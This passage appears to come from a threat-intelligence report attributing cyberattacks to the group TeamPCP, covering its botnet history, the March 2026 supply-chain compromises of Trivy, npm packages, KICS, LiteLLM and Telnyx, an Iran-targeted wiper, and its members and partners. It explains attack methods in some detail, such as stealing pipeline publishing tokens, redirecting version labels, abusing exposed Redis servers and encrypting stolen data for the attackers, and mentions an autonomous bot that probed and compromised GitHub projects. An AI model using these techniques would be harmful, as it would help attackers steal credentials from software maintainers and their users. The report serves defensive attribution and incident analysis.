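| 2 to 4 November | ironern440 logs in to GitLab from the address |
| 5 November | GitLab removes the account |
| 16 November | The address receives shells from a second victim |

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the address served both purposes "simultaneously", but their dates show one use following the other. The two uses could have overlapped on 2 November, though the published timeline gives no times of day. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (2026) gives the shells and logins in the correct order.

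Shared control is far more likely, although the order of events would also fit the hosting company giving the address to a new customer on 2 November. That customer would have had to be the user of the account whose scripts the botnet was running, and the address would have had to go back to receiving shells two weeks later.

In 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz found the name of the second account, least3654, in a disused line of the attackers' code. The attackers might have copied that line from a stranger's script, but GitLab's data show that someone logged in to least3654 from the same address as ironern440.

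This evidence supports high confidence that whoever used the IronErn440 accounts also helped run the botnet. GitLab's login records don't show how many people used the address, and the shell records cover only two victims.

### From the Ray botnet to TeamPCP

The best evidence for the link is TeamPCP's command server. From 21 September 2025, hijacked Ray clusters opened shells to port 666 of 67.217.57.240, and some of these shells lasted until 2 November. PCPcat used the same address, port and /files/ directory in December. The same group probably controlled the server in both periods. Rented servers change hands, but a new tenant would be unlikely to keep the unusual port and the directory and also continue attacking Ray. Other analysts could have noticed the overlap months earlier, because Lumelsky and Elbaz listed the address as an indicator in November 2025 and Rubrik Zero Labs listed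 it as PCPcat's command server a month later.

The domain masscan.cloud extends the connection back to the summer. On 26 July 2025, a hijacked Ray cluster logged a command to download a script from matrix.masscan.cloud. By late 2025, TeamPCP's GitHub account listed masscan.cloud as its website, and Morag found that the domain had been linked to 67.217.57.240 in November.

The account's profile linked to pcp.masscan.cloud, which by April 2026 was forwarding visitors to TeamPCP's Telegram channel. An impostor would therefore have needed control of both the account and the domain. The profile link alone would be weaker evidence, because anyone can list someone else's website.

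But TeamPCP may not have controlled the domain as early as July. The earliest web certificates for it date from 11 May 2025, and someone could have sold or transferred it in between. Morag noticed in February 2026 that masscan.cloud was connected to other large campaigns, but left the lead out because the connection wasn't strong enough.

The rivalry on the clusters is a more serious problem for the attribution, because IronErn440 could have been a competitor of TeamPCP, whose server was certainly in use there. Lumelsky and Elbaz's timeline includes no GitLab login from 67.217.57.240, and they don't identify a script in the ironern440 repository that contacted masscan.cloud. Shells to both command servers lasted until 2 November. A coordinated shutdown could explain this, but if the shells were on the same cluster, its owner could also have ended them all by restarting or cleaning it.

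A matching date also suggests a single group. The first message on TeamPCP's Telegram channel is dated 17 November 2025, the day GitHub removed the botnet's repository, and the group said it was "rebranding". The timing fits attackers replacing a lost identity, but many criminals open Telegram channels, and one matching date could be chance.

The evidence supports high confidence that TeamPCP's operators were attacking Ray clusters by September 2025, and moderate confidence that they were also IronErn440. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and attackers, still listed IronErn440 as a separate actor in the summer of 2026, before Oligo published its case.

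### From TeamPCP to TA-NATALSTATUS

TA-NATALSTATUS is the security company CloudSEK's name for a group that mines cryptocurrency on hijacked Redis servers. CloudSEK's *The Ghost in the Machine* reports that the group looks for Redis databases that have no password and run with full administrator rights. It stores a malicious command as data and sets the database to save its contents in the folder where Linux keeps scheduled tasks, so Linux runs the command. The command downloads a script called ndt.sh, and two more scripts, is.sh and rs.sh, prepare the machine to scan for other victims and infect them. CloudSEK lists the directory /ep9TS2/ as one of the group's fingerprints.

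On 26 July 2025, the Ray cluster logged a download from matrix.masscan.cloud/ep9TS2/ndt.sh. TeamPCP later used the domain in this address, and the directory and file name came from TA-NATALSTATUS.

Two people wouldn't independently choose a directory name like that, but one could easily copy it from the other. CloudSEK has published the path and the script names, and Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the same path had appeared on a different server in June 2025, a month before the Ray attack. A criminal who wanted a ready-made Redis worm could have downloaded the scripts from a live server. If the path was written into the scripts, the criminal would have copied it too, so the path and the script names may be one clue rather than two.

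Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that TA-NATALSTATUS used natalstatus.org as its main server and matrix.masscan.cloud as the backup. This evidence would be much stronger if both names appeared in the same script, because a copycat who kept natalstatus.org as the main server would be sending new victims to the original group. But Lumelsky and Elbaz credit the finding to public reporting, specifically CloudSEK's, and CloudSEK's text and list of indicators don't mention masscan.cloud. A dated copy of the script would help settle the matter.

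Some potentially stronger clues don't match. CloudSEK's other fingerprints are a cryptocurrency wallet and a login key labelled "uc1" that the group leaves on its victims' machines. The indicators for ShadowRay 2.0 include a different wallet and a key labelled "root@archtop". The mismatch doesn't rule out a common operator, because criminals replace both wallets and keys, and the Ray attackers changed wallets more than once. A match would still have been valuable evidence, since a copycat who kept the original wallet would be mining for someone else.

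This kind of resemblance has misled analysts before. Unit 42 (2021) initially attributed a cryptocurrency-mining campaign to a group called TeamTNT because a domain contained the term "zzhreceive", which had appeared in several TeamTNT operations. It reassigned the campaign to another group, WatchDog, after new evidence emerged.

The overlap with TA-NATALSTATUS supports moderate confidence in some connection, such as shared code or a shared server, but only low confidence that the same people were behind both names.

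### How much a published path is worth

A calculation with odds shows why it matters whether a clue was already public. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Ray attackers later became TeamPCP. The analyst then learns that both used the same domain, and judges this to be 100 times likelier if they were the same attackers than if they were not. Multiplying the odds by that factor gives:

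1:99 × 100 = 100:99

The odds that the botnet and the older group share an operator are now about even. The analyst then finds the same unusual file path in malware from both. If the path was secret, this match might be 50 times more likely with a shared operator than with separate ones. If the path was already public, a separate operator could easily have copied it, so the match might be only 3 times more likely.

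| Type of path | Calculation | Probability of the same attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 100:99 × 50 = 5,000:99 | About 98% |
| Already published | 100:99 × 3 = 300:99 | About 75% |

Even 75% may be too high here, because the domain and the path came from the same web address. Multiplying the factors is correct only if the second one measures how much evidence the path adds once the analyst knows the domain. If the domain's owner kept all the malware in that directory, every match on the domain would also match the path. The path would then add no evidence, so its factor would be 1 and the odds would stay about even.

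### Rebrand, shared operators or collaboration

Lumelsky and Elbaz say they can't be certain whether the continuity they found reflects a direct rebrand, shared operators or close collaboration between related groups. All three would leave much the same traces. A group that changes its name can keep its domain and scripts, someone who belongs to two groups can bring tools from one to the other, and partners can lend each other servers.

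Records outside the malware might show which of these possibilities is right. The registrar of masscan.cloud may know who paid for the domain and whether it changed hands. Cryptocurrency transfers could show whether the Redis and Ray miners paid into the same accounts. Oligo thanks Mandiant and GitLab for reviewing the work independently, but that isn't the same as either company publishing its own attribution.

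### When TeamPCP began

Published start dates for TeamPCP range from 2020 to late 2025, mainly because they refer to the beginnings of different things.

| Date | What began | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A Redis worm similar to TA-NATALSTATUS's | CloudSEK's comparison of methods |
| September 2024 | Possibly the ShadowRay 2.0 attacks | An estimate by Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| July 2025 | Ray attacks involving masscan.cloud | A command logged on a hijacked cluster |
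| September 2025 | Ray attacks involving TeamPCP's later command server | Reverse shells to the server |
| November 2025 | The public TeamPCP identity | The first message on its Telegram channel |

Dating TeamPCP to 2020 depends on its uncertain connection to TA-NATALSTATUS and on a second link that headlines about TeamPCP's origins leave out. CloudSEK traced TA-NATALSTATUS back to a worm that the security company Trend Micro had reported in 2020, because both abused Redis in the same way and used a similar chain of scripts. This second link is based on a similarity in methods that had been public for five years.

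The case for 2024 is also weak. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote in 2025 that the Ray botnet "could have been active since September 2024", but described no evidence dated to that month. Rubrik Zero Labs found the password "PCPcat-FRP-Token-2024" in the worm's settings, but the year in a password may mean nothing. Morag thought the group had probably used AI to adapt its scripts, so a language model may have supplied the year.

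Morag concluded from the Telegram messages that TeamPCP had emerged only in late 2025, but noted signs that its members had been active earlier under another name or no name. Cybersecurity Help's *Worm-driven TeamPCP campaign targets cloud environments for large-scale exploitation* differs slightly, reporting that researchers at Flare, Morag's company, found Telegram activity going back to July.

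The TeamPCP name dates reliably to November 2025. The people behind it can be traced back to September 2025 with high confidence, and to July with moderate confidence because the domain could have changed owners.

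## Trivy to LiteLLM: joining five compromises into one campaign

Between 19 and 27 March 2026, attackers compromised five sets of widely used software, starting with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. They then compromised a group of JavaScript packages, Checkmarx's scanner KICS, the model gateway LiteLLM and the telephony package Telnyx. Analysts attribute all five attacks to TeamPCP, which until then had mostly hijacked exposed servers. The evidence for a single campaign is stronger than the evidence linking TeamPCP to older groups, because the attackers needed stolen credentials for each new target and reused channels that only their controller could operate.

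### Nine days in March

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, dates the first attack to 17:43 UTC on 19 March. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido detected a new worm at 20:45 UTC the next day. Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP's Five-Day Siege* (2026) puts the start of the KICS compromise at 12:58 UTC on 23 March, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first malicious LiteLLM release to 10:39 UTC on 24 March.

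| Date | Target | What the attackers did | Probable source of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | Released a malicious version and redirected old version labels to malicious code | Credentials that survived the clean-up of an earlier breach |
| 20 to 22 March | Packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry | Spread a backdoor with CanisterWorm | Publishing tokens from pipelines that ran Trivy |
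| 23 March | Checkmarx KICS | Redirected 35 version labels to malicious code | Credentials from an earlier theft |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | Published two malicious versions | A publishing token from a pipeline that ran Trivy |
| 27 March | Telnyx | Published two malicious versions | A token stolen through LiteLLM or Trivy |

Trivy was a good starting point because many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines, where it can often read the same tokens as the tools that publish releases. The attackers used Aqua's automation account, aqua-bot, to release a malicious version. They also pointed 76 of the 77 version labels for Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so a pipeline set to use a version from 2022 ran code from March 2026. The code copied any credentials it found and then ran the normal scan, so the results looked right.

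CanisterWorm infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute. In this first wave, the attackers ran the spreading tool by hand with stolen tokens. About an hour later they released a version that searched each infected machine for more tokens and used them to spread automatically. Eriksen's copy of that version contained the text "hello123" where the backdoor should have been, so it was probably a test. The first wave is better evidence of a link to the Trivy thefts, since the person running the tool must have had the tokens already.

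On 22 March the attackers returned to Aqua. They uploaded two more malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, then renamed and defaced 44 of Aqua's internal repositories. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the defacement to a second automation account, which could administer both Aqua's public and internal projects. Seven hours before the defacement, someone had used that account to create a branch and immediately delete it, apparently to check that the stolen token worked.

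### How one theft led to the next

The route from Trivy to LiteLLM is the best documented. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three causes: LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy, a scanner that only needed to read code, could therefore also read the token for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used that token to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, without changing LiteLLM's source code.

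Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, call this their "present understanding", and other accounts differ on the details. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* places the theft on GitHub's pipeline service, but Dholakia and Jaff write that everything ran on CircleCI, a competing service. OpenSourceMalware reports that the pipeline installed Trivy through a Linux package manager. If so, LiteLLM's logs should include a build from the evening of 19 March, because Aqua says the malicious program was available for only about three hours and twenty minutes.

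The evidence for the KICS link is weaker. Akamai (2026) writes only that the attackers "appear to have used" credentials from previous attacks. KICS belongs to Checkmarx, so the attackers needed credentials from a company other than Aqua, and these accounts don't identify the pipeline they were stolen from. Aqua's account mistakenly describes KICS as an Aqua product, which, if true, would make the spread easy to explain.

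There are two explanations for how the attackers got Telnyx's publishing token. OpenSourceMalware, citing the security company Endor Labs, considers it most likely that the LiteLLM malware collected the token from a machine that had LiteLLM installed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) instead traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to a token exposure through Trivy. Either route would connect Telnyx to the campaign, but neither account includes a record of the theft.

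### Aqua's incomplete clean-up

Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach of Trivy on 1 March and rotated (replaced) its credentials. It later found that the rotation had been incomplete and that the attackers had kept access through credentials that still worked.

Wiz (2026) attributes the March attack to credentials that Aqua hadn't changed. Mondoo (2026) instead describes a credential rotation that took a few days, during which an attacker with one valid token could have read the new secrets as Aqua created them. Aqua's post-incident analysis, as Trend Micro quotes it, also allows for this possibility.

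The difference matters for attribution because a thief could have saved an unchanged credential and sold it weeks later to someone unconnected to the first breach. To steal the replacement credentials, someone had to be active in Aqua's systems in the first days of March, which makes it more likely that the first intruder, or a close partner, stayed involved.

Containing the second attack also took longer than Aqua first thought. Aqua reports that it had contained it by about 20:38 UTC on 19 March. But ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), a timeline by the Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy, records aqua-bot adding malicious workflows to three Aqua projects about an hour later. Malicious images also remained available until 23 March, when Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) announced their removal.

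### What ties the five attacks together

Outsiders could have copied much of the malware within days, because the poisoned packages had been public downloads and Eriksen's post printed the worm's code. Evidence that the same attackers were responsible is therefore weaker if someone else could have produced it by reusing the code.

| Evidence | Attacks it links | What a copycat could do |
|---|---|---|
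| RSA-4096 public key | Trivy and KICS; LiteLLM and Telnyx | Copy the key, but not read the data it protects |
| Encryption scheme | Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM and Telnyx | Reproduce it exactly, since the methods are standard |
| File and service names, such as sysmon and pglog | Trivy, CanisterWorm and LiteLLM | Reproduce them exactly |
| Command channel on the Internet Computer | Trivy and CanisterWorm | Copy the address, but not issue commands |
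| The domain checkmarx.zone | KICS and LiteLLM | Copy the address, but not issue commands |
| Chain of stolen credentials | Trivy and LiteLLM; less certainly the others | Nothing, without obtaining the credentials |
| TeamPCP's name and public claims | Trivy directly; the others through branding and publicity | Use the name, but not enter Aqua's repositories without access |

The command channels are some of the best evidence linking the attacks. The backdoors in Trivy and CanisterWorm contacted the same "canister", a program hosted on a blockchain network called the Internet Computer. The canister returned the address of more malware to download, or a YouTube link if the backdoor was to do nothing. Whoever controlled it could send instructions to machines infected through either attack. A copycat who kept the canister's address would have given the original attackers control of every newly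 infected machine.

Trend Micro found the Trivy key in KICS, and OpenSourceMalware found the LiteLLM key in Telnyx, but neither post matches the two keys to each other. The domain checkmarx.zone links the two pairs. The KICS malware sent stolen data to it on 23 March, and the LiteLLM backdoor received instructions from it a day later.

TeamPCP's name appears in the malware as "TeamPCP Cloud stealer" and in the archive name tpcp.tar.gz. Aqua acknowledges that these labels could be a false flag, but argues that the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. It cites the use of the Internet Computer as one similarity, but this is weak evidence because Eriksen had never seen a campaign of this kind use a canister before. Someone also defaced Aqua's internal repositories with the group's name, which is stronger evidence because few people could have had the necessary access.

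Apart from the malware, similar comment spam also connects the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises. McCarthy recorded 96 accounts flooding a discussion of the Trivy breach with generic praise in about 30 seconds. Trend Micro reports that 121 hijacked accounts did much the same when a user reported the LiteLLM malware. But the attackers may have rented the accounts from a spam service, whose other customers could have used them too.

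These attacks are hard to distinguish from others by timing alone. The Axios package was also compromised in March 2026, and CrowdStrike attributed that attack to North Korean hackers.

### Who could read the stolen data

The malware combined two common kinds of encryption. It generated a random secret, k, and used it to encrypt the stolen data, D, with a fast method called AES. It then encrypted k with the attackers' public RSA key, P. Leaving out some technical steps:

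C = AES(k, D)

W = RSA(P, k)

The malware sent C and W to the attackers. To recover the data, they needed the private key matching P. With that key, they could decrypt W to get k, then use k to decrypt C.

If the Trivy malware couldn't reach its server and had a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the encrypted files there. Anyone could download the files, but reading them required the private key.

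A shared public key therefore shows that the malware encrypted the stolen data for the same private-key holder, but it is weaker evidence of who launched each attack. The malware's author might keep the private key, let partners choose and attack their own victims, and return part of the stolen data to them. This arrangement is plausible for TeamPCP, which McCarthy describes in ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) as a constellation of related actors, not a single group.

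The credential chain adds evidence that the public key alone can't provide. If Dholakia and Jaff are right, the Trivy malware encrypted LiteLLM's publishing token before sending it out of their pipeline. Whoever published the malicious LiteLLM versions must then have had the private key needed to decrypt the token, or got the token from someone who did. An independent copycat with only the public malware couldn't have decrypted it.

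Together, the command channels, keys and credentials support high confidence that the five attacks were one campaign under shared control, but they don't show whether one team carried out every break-in.

### Separate servers and changing methods

The attackers used different servers for different victims. The Trivy malware sent data to a misspelled version of Aqua's domain, the KICS malware used checkmarx.zone, and the LiteLLM malware used litellm.cloud. The Telnyx malware used another server, which had no domain name. Separate teams might have set these up, but a single team could also have had reason to imitate each victim's domain, because traffic to a familiar-looking name attracts less attention.

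The matching fingerprints of the LiteLLM and Checkmarx servers do not prove that one operator controlled both, although Trend Micro argues that they do. The fingerprint reflects a server's software and settings, and Trend Micro itself identifies the software as probably AdaptixC2, an open-source tool that unrelated attackers can install. Both servers also used the same hosting provider, but unrelated attackers could have done that too.

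The delivery methods also changed. The attackers redirected version labels for Trivy and KICS, used a worm on npm, and uploaded directly to PyPI for LiteLLM. The malware in their first LiteLLM version ran when a program loaded LiteLLM. Thirteen minutes later, they published another version whose malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. They hid the Telnyx malware in audio files.

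These changes look more like the same attackers refining their methods than a change of attackers. OpenSourceMalware reports that audio files had already appeared in malware distributed through the canister on 22 March, five days before the Telnyx compromise. The methods also suited the attackers' access, since they could move version labels when they controlled a GitHub project and publish new versions of an existing package when they had a stolen PyPI token.

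### The wiper aimed at Iran

The malware that the canister distributed on 22 March is harder to explain. It checked whether an infected system used Iran's time zone or language settings. If so, it tried to erase the machine, or every machine in the cluster if the system was running on Kubernetes. Other systems received a backdoor. OpenSourceMalware describes six versions in one day. McCarthy was the first to document the wiper, and Eriksen later analysed it in detail.

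Wiping a machine earns the attackers nothing unless someone paid them to do it, and it removes a source of credentials. OpenSourceMalware suggests that the attackers may have had both financial and political aims, or that someone commissioned the wiper. Trend Micro considers three possible explanations: a Russian criminal hostile to Iran, a false flag, or an operation involving several parties.

The wiper is still linked to the rest of the campaign because it came through the same canister. But it weakens the argument that everyone with access to the canister wanted only money. One member could have added the Iranian branch out of political grievance or a desire to vandalize, without changing the purpose of the other attacks.

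It is also poor evidence of nationality. McCarthy, citing the security company Antiy Labs, notes that TeamPCP's malware mixes Russian folklore terms with English ones and targets both Iran and Israel. He interprets the contradictions as deliberate false flags. Trend Micro has moderate confidence that the group is a small criminal team familiar with Western culture, partly because of its jokes and internet slang. Those clues are also easy to fake, although the attackers had less reason to plant jokes than signs of a foreign government.

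OpenSourceMalware and Trend Micro describe what the wiper could do, but neither identifies an Iranian system that it destroyed.

### Who broke into Trivy in February?

In the earlier breach, on 27 February, someone stole aqua-bot's access token by exploiting a GitHub setting that ran code proposed by outsiders and gave that code access to Aqua's secrets. Accounts differ on who the attacker was.

OpenSourceMalware attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot whose GitHub account was created on 20 February. The bot searched GitHub for projects with unsafe pipeline settings. The security company ARMO counted seven targets, five of which the bot compromised. According to OpenSourceMalware, the intruder also deleted all 178 Trivy releases and briefly made the project private.

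McCarthy thinks the attribution to hackerbot-claw is wrong. He attributes the theft to another account, MegaGame10418, and cites Aqua's finding that the bot's behaviour and software identifier differed from those in the other events. Trend Micro also names MegaGame10418. Aqua's finding deserves more weight because Aqua had internal records that outside researchers lacked.

The two accounts may have found the same weakness independently, since anyone who examined the project could see it. But their different behaviour doesn't prove that different people ran them, because one person could run a bot from one account and work by hand from another. Most likely, a bot probed Trivy, but MegaGame10418 took the token used in the later attack.

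TeamPCP's leader has claimed that an unnamed partner supplied the access to Trivy. That claim would fit a theft by MegaGame10418, who could have been the partner or sold the token to the partner. But neither McCarthy nor Trend Micro shows that MegaGame10418 belonged to TeamPCP or worked with it. As a suspected criminal, the leader also has an obvious reason to blame someone else for the first break-in.

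McCarthy's early timeline suggests when the March attackers began preparing. A GitHub account called DarkSeek3r appeared on 10 March, and its only public activity was to copy the two projects that the attackers later used to insert their code into Trivy. A suspicious change under aqua-bot's name is dated 16 March. The attackers could have faked that date, as they faked others in this campaign, but GitHub itself records when an account opens. If DarkSeek3r belonged to the attackers, they were probably planning the operation nine days before it began.

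The evidence supports high confidence that the March attackers used access left over from the February breach, but only low confidence about whether they carried out that breach themselves.

### Was LiteLLM a deliberate target?

Trend Micro concludes that the campaign didn't specifically target AI infrastructure and that LiteLLM was compromised because its pipeline ran Trivy. The other victims support this view. CanisterWorm hit whatever packages its stolen tokens could publish, and Telnyx is a telephony tool. The LiteLLM malware searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets, especially cryptocurrency wallets. It collected AI providers' API keys along with other credentials on the machine, but Trend Micro found no attempt to tamper with models.

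There is also evidence that the attackers deliberately chose LiteLLM once they had the opportunity. Many projects ran Trivy, so the attackers probably had publishing tokens for other packages too. They registered the domain litellm.cloud specifically for this attack. Trend Micro gives two registration dates, the day before the attack and the day of the attack, but either shows some preparation. LiteLLM was also an attractive target because gateways like it hold model providers' keys.

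Before the LiteLLM attack became public, someone in a Telegram channel used by the extortion group LAPSUS$ predicted another TeamPCP supply-chain attack and mentioned a "35k stars github repo". Stars roughly measure a project's popularity on GitHub. OpenSourceMalware treats the message as advance knowledge of the target, and elsewhere says LiteLLM has 40,000 stars. The match is loose, but it suggests that the attackers valued the project's popularity, whether or not they cared about AI.

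Trivy and KICS fit Endor Labs' argument, cited by OpenSourceMalware, that TeamPCP exclusively attacked security-related software, but LiteLLM and Telnyx don't. The best explanation is that the attackers chose security scanners for their access to other people's credentials, reached LiteLLM through one of them, and then decided LiteLLM was worth attacking. Confidence in this explanation is moderate because the full list of stolen tokens, which would show which other targets the attackers passed over, isn't public.

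Published damage figures measure different things. The largest come from CloudSEK, as cited in Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026).

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 119,000 | Downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions | PyPI |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | Time the LiteLLM versions were available | PyPI |
| About 40 minutes | Time the LiteLLM versions were available | LiteLLM |
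| 3 hours 42 minutes | Time the Telnyx versions were available | PyPI |
| 141 malicious files across at least 66 packages | CanisterWorm's spread on npm | Socket, cited by OpenSourceMalware |
| More than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines | Estimated exposure to the LiteLLM attack | CloudSEK, cited by Codekeeper |

PyPI's figure for LiteLLM's exposure is more reliable than LiteLLM's own, because PyPI operated the registry and published the times between upload, first report and quarantine. Its download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one company may download a package hundreds of times through automated builds, while another may receive it through an internal copy that PyPI can't see.

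CloudSEK describes its totals as reconstructed exposure, not proof that any particular organisation was breached. Its pipeline count is more than three times PyPI's download count, so most of those pipelines can't have fetched the malicious versions directly from PyPI.

Trend Micro initially found no public confirmation that anyone had used the credentials stolen through LiteLLM. Later investigations documented attacks using credentials from the wider campaign. McCarthy summarises research by Wiz in May 2026, which found attackers testing stolen keys, exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours, and copying code and databases. In a case linked to Trivy, Kudelski Security traced activity to four addresses and at least three operating systems. Several people may have shared the stolen keys, or one person may have used several machines.

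## TeamPCP's members, partners and rivals

Most public information about TeamPCP's membership comes from the police, interviews with the hackers, and a Google analyst who joined the group's private chat under a false identity in March 2026. These sources disagree about what kind of group it was. The technical evidence from the March attacks doesn't show how many people took part or how they divided the work.

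### Four descriptions of TeamPCP

Police in Perth, Western Australia, arrested two alleged TeamPCP members in August 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported the arrests and quoted two researchers who had followed the group, Austin Larsen of Google and Charlie Eriksen of Aikido. Pluto Security's *The cast* (2026), an index of the people and groups around the campaign, quotes an interview the group's leader gave to the outlet Inside Darknet in May.

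| Source | Description | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Federal Police (AFP) | A "highly organised syndicate" | An investigation since April, alongside the FBI's |
| Austin Larsen, Google | A "peer community" with "one clear center of gravity" | Google's undercover analyst and leaked chat logs |
| Charlie Eriksen, Aikido | "Not quite organized cybercrime" | Long study of the group's attacks |
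| TeamPCP's leader | More than 17 members, with no "strict leadership structure" | Inside knowledge, with no proof offered |

The police held a press conference the day after the searches. They said they had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and hadn't finished reviewing it, according to ramimac.me's transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). An FBI representative called one of the men the group's alleged leader. When a reporter asked the AFP's Graeme Marshall to confirm this, he said only that police would allege both men were members.

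The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports that police also allege both were "principal participants" who received cryptocurrency for their roles. If someone paid members to do particular jobs, the group had more structure than Larsen describes. But equal partners who split a ransom would also receive cryptocurrency, and the police haven't said who paid whom.

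Larsen told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP had no "single operator". The site itself considers the group's central figure to be a security researcher who set up a chat server called Cybercats. It does not quote Larsen naming anyone, and it reports no charge against the researcher. It describes the researcher and the arrested spokesman as different people, so the spokesman may not have been the group's most influential member.

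Eriksen has doubts about the members' motives and discipline. He thinks they wanted a mix of money, disruption, attention and ideological satisfaction. He also argues that language models let attackers work on a large scale before they learn the caution of professional criminals.

These descriptions differ mostly over the meaning of "organised". The police use the word for a profitable operation with many victims, Larsen denies that there was a chain of command, and Eriksen means a careful business that exists to make money. A careless group of equals would still count as organised under the six criteria if it had shared tools, divided work and a way to use what it stole.

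The number of members depends on who counts as one. РБК-Україна's *Черв'як Shai-Hulud та вигадки ШІ* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, says the private chat had about 12 core members. The leader's figure of more than 17 includes anyone who contributes techniques and works well with the others, so it may include people Pluto Security assigns to partner groups. The chat isn't a reliable membership list because TeamPCP also let in outsiders, including Google's analyst.

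### Who did what

According to Pluto Security, TeamPCP is the core group that wrote the malware and compromised software projects, while partners carried out later stages of the work.

| Partner | Reported work | Evidence from the hackers | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xploitrs | Testing stolen credentials, exploring victims' accounts and copying data | Interviews with both groups | Its spokesman shared a chat server with TeamPCP's |
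| Vect | Ransomware | A public announcement and interviews with both partners | One confirmed deployment by 30 March |
| LAPSUS$ | Extortion and negotiation | A Telegram message and the TeamPCP leader's interview | A statement by Mandiant's chief technology officer |

The link to xploitrs is well supported. The group's spokesman, who uses the name box turtle, told Inside Darknet in April that xploitrs was a separate group that had helped with CanisterWorm, and TeamPCP's leader also described the worm as joint work. Box turtle also claimed that xploitrs led the April compromise of the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. KrebsOnSecurity found box turtle and TeamPCP's spokesman among the administrators of the Cybercats server. This shows they were in contact, but not who tested which credentials. An administrator linked to FulcrumSec, a separate extortion operation, used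 the server too.

Vect rents its ransomware to other criminals. On 27 March box turtle wrote that Vect, xploitrs and TeamPCP were already partners. Pluto Security dates the formal announcement to three days later. The partnership seems to have achieved little. Vect's ransomware permanently destroyed any file larger than 128 kilobytes because it overwrote values needed for decryption, so victims had little reason to pay. TeamPCP's leader said that Vect had never made the group any money, and box turtle said that Vect should never have been involved.

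The best evidence linking LAPSUS$ to TeamPCP is the confirmation by Mandiant's Charles Carmakal, because Google, which owns Mandiant, had its own source inside TeamPCP. The Telegram message is weaker evidence than it first seemed. OpenSourceMalware treated it as evidence of advance knowledge of the LiteLLM attack, but Pluto Security dates it to 26 March, two days after that attack and one day before the Telnyx compromise. If that date is right, the message can't be evidence of advance knowledge of the LiteLLM attack, though it may still show knowledge of TeamPCP's plans.

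The division of work was also less clear than the table suggests. Pluto Security says xploitrs processed credentials, but it also describes a "red/negotiation team" with the same job under both Vect and LAPSUS$. The arrangement may have changed when relations with Vect cooled, or several partners may have processed different parts of the same set of stolen credentials.

The evidence supports high confidence that TeamPCP worked with all three partners, but only moderate confidence in who did what.

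### Aliases, groups and programs

Some of the names in reports on TeamPCP refer to people or software. Pluto Security treats PCPcat, ShellForce and DeadCatx3 as names TeamPCP has used for itself, so counting them as partners would mean counting the same people more than once. Box turtle also appeared as "canister turtl", a name adopted for the CanisterWorm operation.

CipherForce is harder to classify. Unit 42 and Rami McCarthy had described it as a group in TeamPCP's coalition. In the May interview, the leader instead said that it was TeamPCP's private ransomware program, that it had hit about 15 companies in its first month, and that it wasn't in use during the supply-chain attacks. Pluto Security accepted this as a correction.

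The leader should know what CipherForce was, but he may also want to hide a partner. The two descriptions are compatible if TeamPCP wrote the program and a separate team used it against victims. Payment records and negotiation accounts could show whether such a team existed. The leader's claim that CipherForce was idle also needs checking. On 30 March the SANS Internet Storm Center, which published regular updates on the campaign, reported that TeamPCP was running "dual ransomware operations". If CipherForce was one of the two, that claim is wrong.

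Pluto Security lists LAPSUS$ as TeamPCP's partner and ShinyHunters, which steals data and demands payment for it, as an enemy. But in November 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had reported on a group called Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, thought to combine LAPSUS$, ShinyHunters and a third gang, Scattered Spider. The same person could therefore have belonged to both LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters, and TeamPCP's dispute may have involved only some of the people using the ShinyHunters name.

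### From stealing credentials to selling access

An access broker sells a way into a victim's systems and leaves the intrusion to the buyer. TeamPCP's alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity in a July 2026 interview that he had started offering access for sale about a year earlier, when he needed help making money from stolen GitHub credentials.

The March attacks greatly increased the supply of stolen credentials, and police estimate that the campaign exposed more than 500,000. A stolen credential is useful only until its owner replaces it, and a group of a dozen or so people couldn't explore thousands of networks in that time. Selling credentials or sharing them with partners brought in more people to use them. Google shortened the time the group had by warning Amazon and Microsoft, which then cancelled stolen credentials, according to Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran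 banda de hackers* (2026), which also recounts WIRED's reporting.

The SANS Internet Storm Center noted Vect's "mass affiliate program" on 27 March and wrote a day later that the campaign had entered a "monetization phase". TeamPCP's leader said the group was "operating more as an access broker" by the time of the European Commission breach.

TeamPCP later tried to buy access as well. In May, soon after its Shai-Hulud worm's source code appeared online, it offered $1,000 in the cryptocurrency Monero to whoever could carry out the largest supply-chain attack with the code. Entrants scored points based on how often people downloaded the packages they compromised. According to the security company Dataminr, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, TeamPCP saw the contest as a way to recruit people and planned to buy any valuable access entrants obtained.

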